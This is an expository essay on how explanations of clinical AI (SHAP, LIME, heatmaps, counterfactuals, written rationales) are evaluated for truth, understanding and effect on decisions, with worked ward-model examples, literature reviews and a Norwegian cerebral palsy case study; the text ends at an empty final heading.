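# Evaluating Explanations of Clinical AI with Developers, Clinicians and Patients

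## Clinical AI explanations and the people who use them

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned model to support diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or triage. Developers train the model on the records of past patients rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match what happened to those patients as closely as possible. Radiologists use such software to help read scans, and emergency departments can use it to estimate which arrivals will need a bed. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) built models that recommend treatments for ward patients whose condition is getting worse.

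Many of these systems come with an explanation, meaning an account of why the model gave a particular output. The procedure that produces this account is called an explanation method. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) describe a typical example in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*. Their Danish early warning system uses 27 laboratory values and six vital signs from a patient's record to estimate the risk, from 0 to 100%, of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), acute kidney injury or acute lung injury. They trained and tested it on 163,050 hospital admissions. Beside the risk, the display ranks the ten measurements that influenced it most. For one patient with a sepsis risk of 76.2%, fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin (a blood protein) ranked highest. The system includes this list because a clinician who sees a high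 risk can choose a targeted treatment only after working out which measurements raised it.

### Why many models are opaque

Traditional early warning scores are simple enough for a nurse to work out on paper. A linear model is nearly as easy to understand. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so anyone who has the coefficients can see what each input does. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that models can't be read this way if they are deep neural networks or tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Both perform too many operations for anyone to follow one input through them. Even small networks have this problem. An example network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) has only 40 artificial neurons in its hidden layers but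 941 adjustable weights, and the leading networks of that time had more than ten million.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A hospital that licenses a deep network from a vendor may face both problems. Rudin also doubts that hospitals need such models, because complex classifiers are often no more accurate than much simpler ones when the data are well prepared and structured, with meaningful inputs such as ages, diagnoses and lab values. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, think that simpler methods do perform worse for many uses. Predicting deterioration may be such a use. In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency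 department admission*, boosted decision trees beat both logistic regression (a linear method) and the traditional warning scores on internal and external test data. That result does not settle the dispute, because the best simple model a determined team could build would be harder to beat than one logistic regression.

Some models are interpretable by design, so a person can read the reasons for a prediction directly from the model. One clinical example is the 2HELPS2B score, described in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. It estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of seizures from six items: the patient's seizure history and five patterns in a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A clinician who gets a high score can name every item behind it, and the explanation cannot disagree with the model because they are the same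 thing. However, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar note in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that the rationale of an openly written model can still be hard to follow.

For models that nobody can read directly, developers use post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training.

### Attributions, and one worked by hand

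An attribution gives each input a share of the model's output. LIME is one of the two dominant attribution methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To calculate these contributions, LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with some entries switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The small model's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the original model only for records similar to that patient's.

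The other method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Chen and colleagues explain the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Each employee's share is the extra profit when that person joins, averaged over the groups that person could join. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the employees and its output as the profit.

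An imaginary ward model uses two signs, high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen) and low blood pressure, to predict whether a patient will deteriorate. The model gives a risk of 0.10 with neither sign, 0.30 with high lactate only, 0.20 with low blood pressure only and 0.60 with both. For a patient with both signs, the share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.60 credited to each sign depends on which is added first, so the Shapley rule averages each sign's contribution over both orders.

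| Order of adding the signs | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Blood pressure first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Lactate gets 0.30 and blood pressure 0.20, which add up to the rise of 0.50. For n inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

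where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. With two inputs both weights come to one half, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never shrinks when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The price is computation. With 33 inputs, as in the Danish system, there are more than eight billion sets to try, so software that uses the method has to estimate or take shortcuts that suit one type of model.

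The two attributions don't show that the signs interact. Alone, lactate adds 0.20 and blood pressure adds 0.10, which would give 0.40 for a patient with both. The model gives 0.60 because it treats the combination as especially dangerous, and the Shapley rule splits the extra 0.20 evenly between the signs. A second model that gave 0.40 for lactate alone, 0.30 for blood pressure alone and 0.60 for both would have no such interaction, yet this patient's attributions would be the same. Imrie and colleagues name this as a limitation of the whole family of methods, because inputs often act jointly and a list of separate shares does not show this.

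The shares also depend on the baseline, which in the table is a patient with neither sign. On a ward where low blood pressure is normal, a hospital might instead use a patient who already has it. The starting risk is then 0.20, lactate gets the full 0.40 and blood pressure gets nothing, though neither the model nor the patient has changed. Chen and colleagues call the choice of baseline "somewhat arbitrary" and show that it heavily influences the result. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, starts from the model's average prediction. This avoids picking a single reference patient, but the shares then depend on the population used to calculate the average.

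An attribution also does not identify causes in the body. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, a paper on a triage model, includes an explicit warning about this. Lactate's 0.30 is its share of the model's output, and it gives a doctor no reason to think that lowering lactate would reduce the patient's risk by that amount.

### Heatmaps, counterfactuals, past cases and written reasons

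A list of scores for every pixel in an image would be useless to a reader, so developers draw the attribution over the image as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) mentions cancer and COVID-19 among the uses in medical imaging, where the map colours the regions of a scan that mattered most to the classification. Some methods find these regions by masking parts of the image and observing how the output changes, while others calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Rudin objects that a heatmap shows which region mattered but not how the model used it. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially alike. Similarly, a bright patch over the lower left lung could come from a model that responds to pneumonia or from one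 that responds to a scar or a chest drain.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the model to give another output. To find one, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for the closest altered version of the patient's data that gives the wanted output, using a distance measure that favours changing few inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* uses a model that estimates diabetes risk, and one person's explanation is that their score would have been 0.51 if their two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. The altered data may describe an impossible patient. *CERTIFAI* (2019) includes a person at high risk of diabetes whose prediction would change if their glucose were 34 lower. When the search ran without limits on what it could alter, it proposed a body mass index of 10.1.

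Counterfactuals and attributions measure different things, as the ward model shows. Suppose a nurse finds that the cuff had slipped and the patient's blood pressure is normal. Subtracting blood pressure's share from the risk gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, but the model's output with the corrected reading is 0.30.

Doctors often reason from patients they remember, and AI systems can similarly explain a prediction by showing similar past cases. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts whether breast cancer will return and explains the prediction by comparison with earlier cases. Its developers surveyed 32 oncologists, who rated it favourably, but a survey of opinions cannot show that anyone's predictions improved. Similar cases can also help clinicians question a prediction. Imrie and colleagues see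 reason to doubt it if the cases do not look alike to an expert or if the model got those earlier patients wrong.

The newest form is the written rationale, in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer in ordinary language. A model asked whether the ward patient needs urgent review might answer yes and add that high lactate with low blood pressure suggests sepsis. Nothing guarantees that those reasons produced the answer. Written rationales are easy to confuse with a technique that *From Explainability to Action* (2025) recommends for mental health screening, in which a language model turns the SHAP values of a separate prediction model into a paragraph that a clinician can read during a visit. That paragraph puts an attribution into words, so it also lacks whatever the attribution left out.

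### One prediction or the whole model

The examples so far each concern one patient, but people also want to know how a model behaves in general. Amann and colleagues illustrate the difference with laboratory tests. Doctors understand the chemistry of a blood test but cannot explain an individual result. Explanation methods for clinical AI offer some insight into both a model's general behavior and its individual results.

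Researchers usually explain a model's overall behaviour by averaging its explanations for many patients, and the average can rank inputs differently from the explanation for a single patient. In a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 88 have neither sign, ten have low blood pressure only and two have both. Blood pressure's average share is (10 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.014, and lactate's is (2 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.006. Blood pressure therefore ranks first for the ward, while lactate ranks first for the two patients in most danger. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, lactate was not among the three dominant inputs for the whole group of patients, yet it contributed to one patient's risk of 0.84.

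Another way to explain a whole model is to distil it into something simpler. Imrie and colleagues cite a model with 115 variables from which researchers extracted readable rules that use only three. Such rules only approximate the original model, and shorter rules are likely to miss more.

### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Developers want explanations that help them find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that relies on such a correlation scores well on test data from the same source but fails elsewhere. Its accuracy on that test data doesn't reveal the problem, but an attribution that ranks the identification number near the top reveals it immediately. Developers can also handle more complicated displays than other users can.

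Clinicians have to make decisions about a patient, often within minutes. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes a clinician with deep medical training and little knowledge of machine learning who has just received a high-risk alert. This clinician needs to understand the prediction only well enough to decide whether to intervene. A senior cardiologist and an overworked resident also differ in how much time and trust they can give. Amann and colleagues think explanations are most valuable when the software's advice conflicts with clinical judgement, because the doctor can check whether the inputs behind the advice make medical sense. The hope is that doctors will then follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

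Patients want to understand their care and to be able to question it. According to Imrie and colleagues, they are likely to ask which of their characteristics led to the prediction, which other patients are similar, and what they could change. Counterfactuals are attractive for answering the last question when the input is something like smoking, but pointless when it is age. A ranked list of lab values does not suit most patients. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa that reaches people directly through their phones, calls for a plain explanation, in the local language, of what the system found and why. In a hospital, the explanation usually reaches the patient through the doctor, if at all, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that a design centred on the clinician tends to leave out the patient, whom the decision affects most.

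Hospitals and regulators are further from patient care and want to check that the system is safe. Hospital administrators need documentation and a record they can audit. Regulators may want to know which inputs a model relies on, whether it agrees with established medicine and whether it carries over biases from its training data. Imrie and colleagues report that the American Joint Committee on Cancer is stricter and requires explicit risk equations, which rules out unreadable models, however well they are explained.

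### Four ways an explanation can be good

Because people use explanations for such different purposes, "a good explanation" has no single meaning. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies and describes several competing definitions of the qualities that researchers measure. Four terms cover most of these qualities. Stability, which some authors call consistency, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what clinicians or medical knowledge would say. Usefulness is whether a person does a given task better or faster with the explanation than without it.

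Clinicians may find an explanation plausible even when it misdescribes the model, and may doubt one that is accurate. Suppose the ward model responds to whether a doctor ordered a lactate test, regardless of the result. Most clinicians would accept "high lactate" as an explanation, but it would be wrong. "Someone ordered the test" would seem odd to them, but it is accurate, and developers need to see it.

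## The argument that applying an explanation method is not enough

An explanation method always produces an output, even when that output is inaccurate or no one can use it. If a developer runs SHAP on the ward model, for example, it produces a ranked list for every patient. Displaying that list doesn't show that it helps. It can help a patient only if the explanation is true of the model, the reader understands it and needs the information in it, and the reader then makes a better decision than they would have without it. Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed, and success with one group of readers does not guarantee success with another. Developers who want to show that an explanation works therefore need evidence for every step, and for most steps that evidence has to come from the people who will use the explanation.

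### An explanation can be false

When the display ranks lactate first, the developers are in effect claiming that lactate moved the model's output more than any other input. That claim can sound plausible and still be wrong. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) warn in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that a post hoc method that imitates a model's predictions may use different features from the model itself. Suppose again that the ward model responds to whether a doctor ordered a lactate test. Doctors mostly order the test for patients who turn out to have high lactate, so a small imitation model based on high lactate would match most of the ward model's outputs but give the wrong reason for them.

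Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody has an objective ground truth for settling such disagreements, and that an attacker can fool SHAP. Approximate versions of SHAP may query the model with artificial records that no real patient would produce, and a dishonest developer can make the model behave differently on those records. Cinà and colleagues recommend leaving such records out of the calculation. A false explanation may be worse than none, because the reader stops looking. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues call the mistaken impression that a post hoc explanation has made a black box clearer "ersatz understanding".

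Developers can look for false explanations without involving any readers. For instance, they can change the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes as the ranking implies. Clinicians' agreement with an explanation is not evidence that it describes the software correctly, because they can't work out from medical knowledge what the software computes.

### A true explanation may not be understood, or may not matter

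How easily a reader can interpret an explanation depends partly on the data. Cinà and colleagues contrast scans with health records. A highlighted region of a scan does not show what the model responded to there, whereas a list of influential inputs from a health record, such as glucose and body mass index, is easier to judge because each input has a clear meaning by itself.

Clear inputs can still mislead. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that readers find it hard not to interpret an explanation causally. They may then trust a model because its explanation confirms what they already believed, or dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. A doctor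 might reject the model for this, but the visit does carry information, since families and staff call a priest when they expect a death. The model becomes dangerous in a hospital with different visiting habits. The explanation is true in both hospitals, so a reader needs more than the explanation to see where the model will fail.

An explanation can also seem too simple to trust. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and showed them three kinds of explanation. Researchers often praise attribution scores for their simplicity, but the interviews suggested that this simplicity could make clinicians doubt them. The interviewers recruited participants through their own networks, so the study shows that some clinicians react this way but not how common the reaction is.

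Whether an explanation is enough also depends on the task. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, think an attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism. For example, a nurse deciding whom to see first may need only the risk, while a doctor choosing between fluids and antibiotics needs more than a ranking of features with lactate at the top.

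Researchers have to ask questions with right and wrong answers to find out whether readers understand an explanation. They could show nurses the attributions for the ward patient with both signs and ask what the model would output if blood pressure were normal. A nurse who subtracts blood pressure's share will get it wrong, as in the example of the slipped cuff. That nurse might still rate the display as very clear, so a rating cannot replace the question. Researchers learn whether the information matters to the task by watching the work, or by asking what readers would do differently if they had it.

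### An understood explanation may leave decisions no better, or make them worse

Even a perfect explanation shows only why the model gave its output, not that the output is right. Some asthma drugs raise lactate in patients whose tissues have plenty of oxygen. For such a patient, the ward model might give a high risk and the display might correctly rank lactate first. The doctor might understand the display completely and still treat the wrong problem, with more confidence than before.

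Mattioli and Pelillo write that one fault of current explanation methods is that they can raise confidence without improving decisions. Abgrall and colleagues report that people seem less able to spot a model's major errors when it comes with prominent explanations, and that too much information may be one cause. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how developers present them and how clinicians interpret them.

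A rise in trust is therefore a poor measure of success. For example, in an imaginary trial the software advises on 100 patients, with two possible decisions for each, and is right about 80 of them.

| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 patients): clinician follows it | 70 | 76 |
| AI wrong (20 patients): clinician overrules it | 12 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (100 patients) | 82 | 81 |

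With the explanation, clinicians follow the software for 91 patients instead of 78, and a questionnaire would probably find that they trust it more. But they make one more mistake in total, because under-reliance falls from ten patients to four while over-reliance rises from eight to 15. If the software's mistakes are the dangerous kind, such as sending home a patient with sepsis, the harm could be much greater than one would expect from a single extra mistake.

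The evidence for this step has to come from clinicians making decisions, which researchers then compare with what the patients turned out to have. The cases must include some that the model gets wrong. The comparison group should see the model's output without the explanation, because if it sees no output at all, the measured effect of the explanation will include the effect of the model's accuracy.

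Checking whether an explanation is true still matters when a trial like this shows better decisions. The hospital has good reason to keep the display for that version of the software, but a false explanation can help by accident, perhaps by making a tired doctor take a second look, and the benefit might vanish with the next update. When a trial shows no benefit, developers can also use the earlier checks to decide whether to repair the explanation, redesign the display or give up.

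### What serves one group may fail another

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, describe transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users. If they are right, a result from one group does not show how well an explanation works for others. For Mattioli and Pelillo, a good explanation gives a physician enough causal detail to justify an intervention, and gives a patient a story in everyday language that connects symptoms to causes. Ploug and Holm (2025) go further in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, arguing that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests at all.

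Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, are less worried. They compare an explanation to a laboratory result, which is meant for the clinician, who then paraphrases it for the patient. Developers would then not have to design a separate display for hospital patients, but evidence would still be needed that the doctor understands the explanation and that the patient understands the doctor's version, which may omit or add something. Explanations also need a separate test with developers, because those that help developers find a fault before release may not belong on a ward screen, and a display that clinicians are indifferent to may still be useful to developers.

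### How rarely anyone checks

Most work on explanation methods includes none of these tests. Saarela and Podgorelec (2024), in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 512 journal articles from January 2021 to February 2024 that applied explanation methods to practical problems. Health was the largest field, but the sample also covers others such as finance and manufacturing. In more than 58% of the articles, the researchers did not evaluate their explanations. About 20% relied on anecdotal evidence, about 19% used a quantitative measure and about 8% asked experts in the field, with some presumably doing more than one. Even the 8% may overstate how often anyone studied usefulness, since an expert's approval mostly shows that an explanation is plausible. Röber and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues of more than 300 papers, in which only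 20% of the teams had evaluated their work with users.

The most detailed count for healthcare comes from Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, who searched five databases in May 2024 for evaluations with people. Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached their last round of screening, 84 had no user study. In 39 more, the researchers had not evaluated the explanation they had created, and in 18 the participants lacked relevant knowledge, as when people with no medical background judge predictions about breast cancer. After further exclusions, 82 papers remained. The 84 papers without a user study are 31% of the 274, but the share is probably higher in the field as a whole, because the search favoured papers that mention users.

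Of the 82 studies, 75 included participants with formal medical training, such as doctors, residents or medical students. Only three examined how people who had experienced a health condition responded to the explanations, and only three looked at explanations as a way to improve the model. About half of the studies that used only quantitative methods had 16 participants or fewer, which is enough to detect a large effect on decisions but not a modest one. Neither review covers papers from after May 2024, so more recent practice may differ.

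### Validation instead of explanation

Some critics think researchers should stop explaining individual predictions and spend the effort on showing that the software works. The ethicist Alex John London set out this position in 2019, and Blackman and Veerapen quote him at length. London argues that doctors often do not know why treatments work, and that careful testing has been a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory suggested that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later proved the theory false. Other critics point to metformin and many antidepressants, which doctors prescribe to great effect without fully knowing how they work. If patients benefit from these drugs, the critics see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. They also argue that a less accurate model, chosen because doctors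 can follow it, will miss diagnoses and harm patients.

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) make a narrower objection. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not decide whether to believe it about one patient. In a single case, users often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and have to fall back on intuition. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* combines both lines of thought and argues that trust should come from rigorous validation and from impact studies, which measure how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together.

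Opponents reply that a drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a model may do badly at another hospital in the same city. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote describes software for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem of training data and open development, and that explaining the output does not make a model work in new places. They are right about this example, since an explanation would not have fixed the lighting. Their answer is weaker against faults that a description of the training data would not reveal. Abgrall and colleagues describe COVID-19 models that relied on the letter marking the right side of an X-ray, which researchers discovered partly by using heatmaps.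 This fits Ghassemi's position, because the discovery concerns the model in general and not a decision about one patient.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy", because developers can do both and explanations may let them discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. The best-known case is a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients aggressive intensive care and those patients did well. London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under standard care, and that even a simple system would have learned the danger of asthma if its data had included treatments. That is fair, and the pattern is harmless in a forecast of deaths under existing care, but it could kill people if a hospital used the forecast to decide who needs intensive care. An explanation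 can reveal such a pattern, but someone who knows the software's purpose has to judge it.

If a hospital removes the explanations, nobody has to test whether they are true. But the validation position still includes the claim that clinicians who see only a validated output decide at least as well as those who also see an explanation. Testing this claim requires comparing the two groups, as a supporter of explanations would. The model's accuracy alone is not enough evidence, because people respond differently to software's advice than to their own judgement. The impact studies that *In humble defence* asks for would supply part of the evidence if they included a group that sees explanations. A vendor who keeps the explanations also has to validate the product with them switched on, because a heatmap may persuade doctors to accept wrong advice.

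### Interpretable models instead of post hoc explanations

Rudin objects only to post hoc explanations. If one matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin therefore wants developers to build models that people can read directly. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts strokes as accurately as the best machine learning methods and is as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

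Blackman and Veerapen argue that readability can never be free in principle. Let A be all the models that could do a task, E the ones among them that people can read, and R(f) the error rate of a model f on future patients. Because E is part of A,

min R(f) over E ≥ min R(f) over A.

The best readable model can't outperform the best model of any kind. This is correct, but it proves less than they suggest. The two can perform equally well, and Rudin claims that they often nearly do. The comparison is also between the best possible models, while developers have to choose a model using a limited number of records. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in those records and then do worse on new patients than a simpler one. Developers need test data to find out which model does better on a given task.

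Defenders of post hoc methods say that an approximate explanation can still be a real one. Blackman and Veerapen endorse Holm's (2023) comparison of such explanations with the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave and still helps people understand them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, likewise conclude that these explanations are useful, though not a "silver bullet". The comparison is a good one, but physicists know at what pressures and temperatures the gas law stops working, while users of a post hoc explanation rarely know for which patients it stops describing the model. They can find out only with a fidelity test.

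A truly readable model makes that test unnecessary, but not every model labelled readable is. In the review by Saarela and Podgorelec, 12% of the articles used only models that their developers called intrinsically explainable. Of these models, 19% were deep neural networks, which mostly relied on visualisations. A visualisation shows only part of a network's calculation, so developers still have to show that the visualisation is accurate. The other steps remain even when a model is truly readable. A doctor can misread a six-item score or follow it when it is wrong, and a patient may not benefit from it.

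### Explanation as a duty

Amann and colleagues argue that leaving explanations out of clinical AI threatens core values of medicine. They judge it by four principles that medical ethicists widely use: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They argue that patients need to know which inputs weigh most to see whether the software's goals match their own. A model designed to maximise survival may not suit someone who cares more about reducing suffering. Doctors cannot protect patients from wrong predictions they cannot check, and developers can correct discrimination more easily when they can see which inputs cause it. Amann and colleagues respond to the comparison with poorly understood drugs by arguing that ignorance about existing treatments does not excuse withholding an explanation of AI when one is possible.

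Much of this argument depends on whether explanations help doctors catch errors, help developers find bias and leave patients better informed. If studies found that doctors caught no more errors with explanations, the argument from avoiding harm would be much weaker. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* treats explainability as one reason among several, without automatic priority over the rest. Weighing it against the other reasons requires knowing how much good the explanations do.

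Another part of the argument concerns fairness rather than better decisions. *"Just" accuracy?* holds that a fair procedure for allocating medical resources requires explainability. If software helps decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, the person who doesn't get it can reasonably want to know why and to object, even if the decision was correct. Whether the law grants a right to such an explanation is a separate question.

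Someone who accepts this duty can ignore trials of clinicians' accuracy, but has more reason to ask for evidence that explanations are true and that patients understand them. A patient refused a bed might be told that low lactate counted against them, when the model's output actually depended on nobody having ordered the test. The patient would then appeal on the wrong grounds. A true explanation that the patient could not understand would not help them appeal either. The natural test is whether patients can use the explanation to identify a mistake in their own case.

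Blackman and Veerapen doubt that the duty exists when a clinician makes the final decision. They examined 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. In their view, consent has never required an account of mechanisms. They cite an estimate that up to two in three patients have a medically unexplained symptom, and note that about half of clinical guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. A doctor who consults a black box as one source among many can still give the patient reasons. They would rule out only black boxes that decide alone.

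Their position relies on a clinician who can disagree with the software when it is wrong. Yet they cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use this finding to question whether explanations will help doctors correct errors, but it weakens their own safeguard just as much. If doctors cannot recognise a wrong prediction, keeping a doctor in charge protects the patient less than it appears to, with or without an explanation.

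## Finding out what each group needs explained

Before developers can test whether an explanation serves its readers, they must decide who the readers are and what those readers need to understand. Software engineers record such decisions as requirements. An explanation requirement states what must be explained, to whom, in what situation and for what purpose.

### The parts of an explanation requirement

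*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) gives an early, exact definition of an explainability requirement. The developer names a target group G, a context C, an explanandum X (what needs explaining) and an aspect Y of it. The system meets the requirement if some means can produce an explanation that lets any representative of G understand that aspect of X in that context. If G is nurses, an explanation that only the most expert nurse can follow fails. The means can be a human expert, as an earlier version of the definition in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) allows, but an explanation that exists only in theory does not count.

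In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) thought this approach left open exactly what developers should explain. They reviewed 229 papers, discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists, and settled on a slightly different form. A system is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if an explainer E gives A information that enables A to understand X in C. Their criticism seems a little unfair, since Köhl's form also has a place for the thing explained, and neither form tells a developer what to put there. Their more useful change is to make the explainer a separate entry.

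Neither form includes a goal. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare the existing definitions in *In Terms of Explainability* and argue for including one. Clinical AI needs a goal because it determines how much understanding is enough. For the imaginary ward model, three requirements might look like this.

| | Developer | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom | Engineers who maintain the model | Ward nurses with no training in machine learning | Adults with no medical training |
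| What | Which inputs the output depends on across all patients | Which readings raised this patient's risk, and how old they are | What the software contributed to a decision, and which facts about the patient it used |
| Situation | Before release, with days to investigate | Mid-shift, with a minute or two | At the bedside, talking with a doctor |
| Purpose | Find and repair faults | Decide whether to repeat a reading or call a doctor | Ask questions and point out mistakes |

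The SHAP list from the ward model does not fully meet any of these needs. It shows the nurse which readings raised the predicted risk, but not that the blood pressure reading is four hours old. It shows the developer only one patient at a time. The patient gets the explanation from the doctor, so the developers also have to find out whether the doctor can pass the information on.

For a real ward, the entries in such a table are guesses until someone checks them. A Norwegian team found that its guess about clinicians was wrong.

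### The cerebral palsy study

Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder that results from damage to the developing brain. Norwegian hospitals screen infants for it if they had complications before or during birth. Nine out of ten of these infants do not have the condition, but specialists can rarely make a confident diagnosis before a child is one or two years old. A hospital and university in Trondheim used 557 videos to develop a model that estimates an infant's risk from three minutes of video.

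Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the team that turned this model into an application. The study lasted 18 months and involved nine infants and three clinicians. One researcher observed the clinic for 73 hours, and the researchers also interviewed the developers and sat in on their meetings. To limit any effect on the infants' care, the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment.

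The developers had assumed that clinicians would want detailed explanations of the model's inner workings, but none of the explanation methods they tried satisfied the clinicians. They then asked the clinicians what they would need and showed them mock-ups, but the clinicians were unfamiliar with AI and could not say. So the team decided to show them only the prediction and wait for questions.

The model predicted a 1% risk for Infant 1, which matched the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. It also predicted 1% for Infant 2, but the clinicians had noticed slightly worrying signs. Hanne, the specialist, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

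The developers then spent three days watching the clinicians work. During one examination, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy that two colleagues did not. She replayed a ten-second clip, pointing and making noises to hint at what she saw. By the third replay both colleagues agreed with her, though nobody had put into words what they saw. The developers concluded that the software could become part of this practice if it showed clinicians which parts of the video to replay, so they built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch.

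Infant 3's overall predicted risk was 8%, but the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it appears alone. They used the graph in the same way for infants 4 to 7 and 9, and broadly agreed with the predictions. For infant 8, the model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant scored poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to watch the child more closely.

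The developers realised afterwards that they themselves had wanted technical explanations, because they felt responsible for whether the predictions were right. Both wishes were reasonable, but they belong in different requirements.

The graph shows when the model's risk estimate rose but not why, much as a heatmap marks a region without showing how the model used it. Specialists could fill the gap with their own skill at reading infants' movements, but a parent could not. Hanne's remark that she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw overstates what the graph shows. The model might have responded to the fist or to something else in the same five seconds, such as a change in the lighting. Sporsem and colleagues warn of this illusion of understanding. Clinicians who think the software reasons as they do may give its output too much weight, and may blame themselves when it differs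 from their own judgment.

The study is good evidence about how requirements emerge but weak evidence about whether the graph improves care. The clinicians trusted and used the graph, but only one serious disagreement arose, and Sporsem and colleagues report no later diagnosis that would settle it. Two co-authors were also informants, and one of them may profit if the application is sold, although neither collected or analysed the data.

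### Evaluative AI and what it costs

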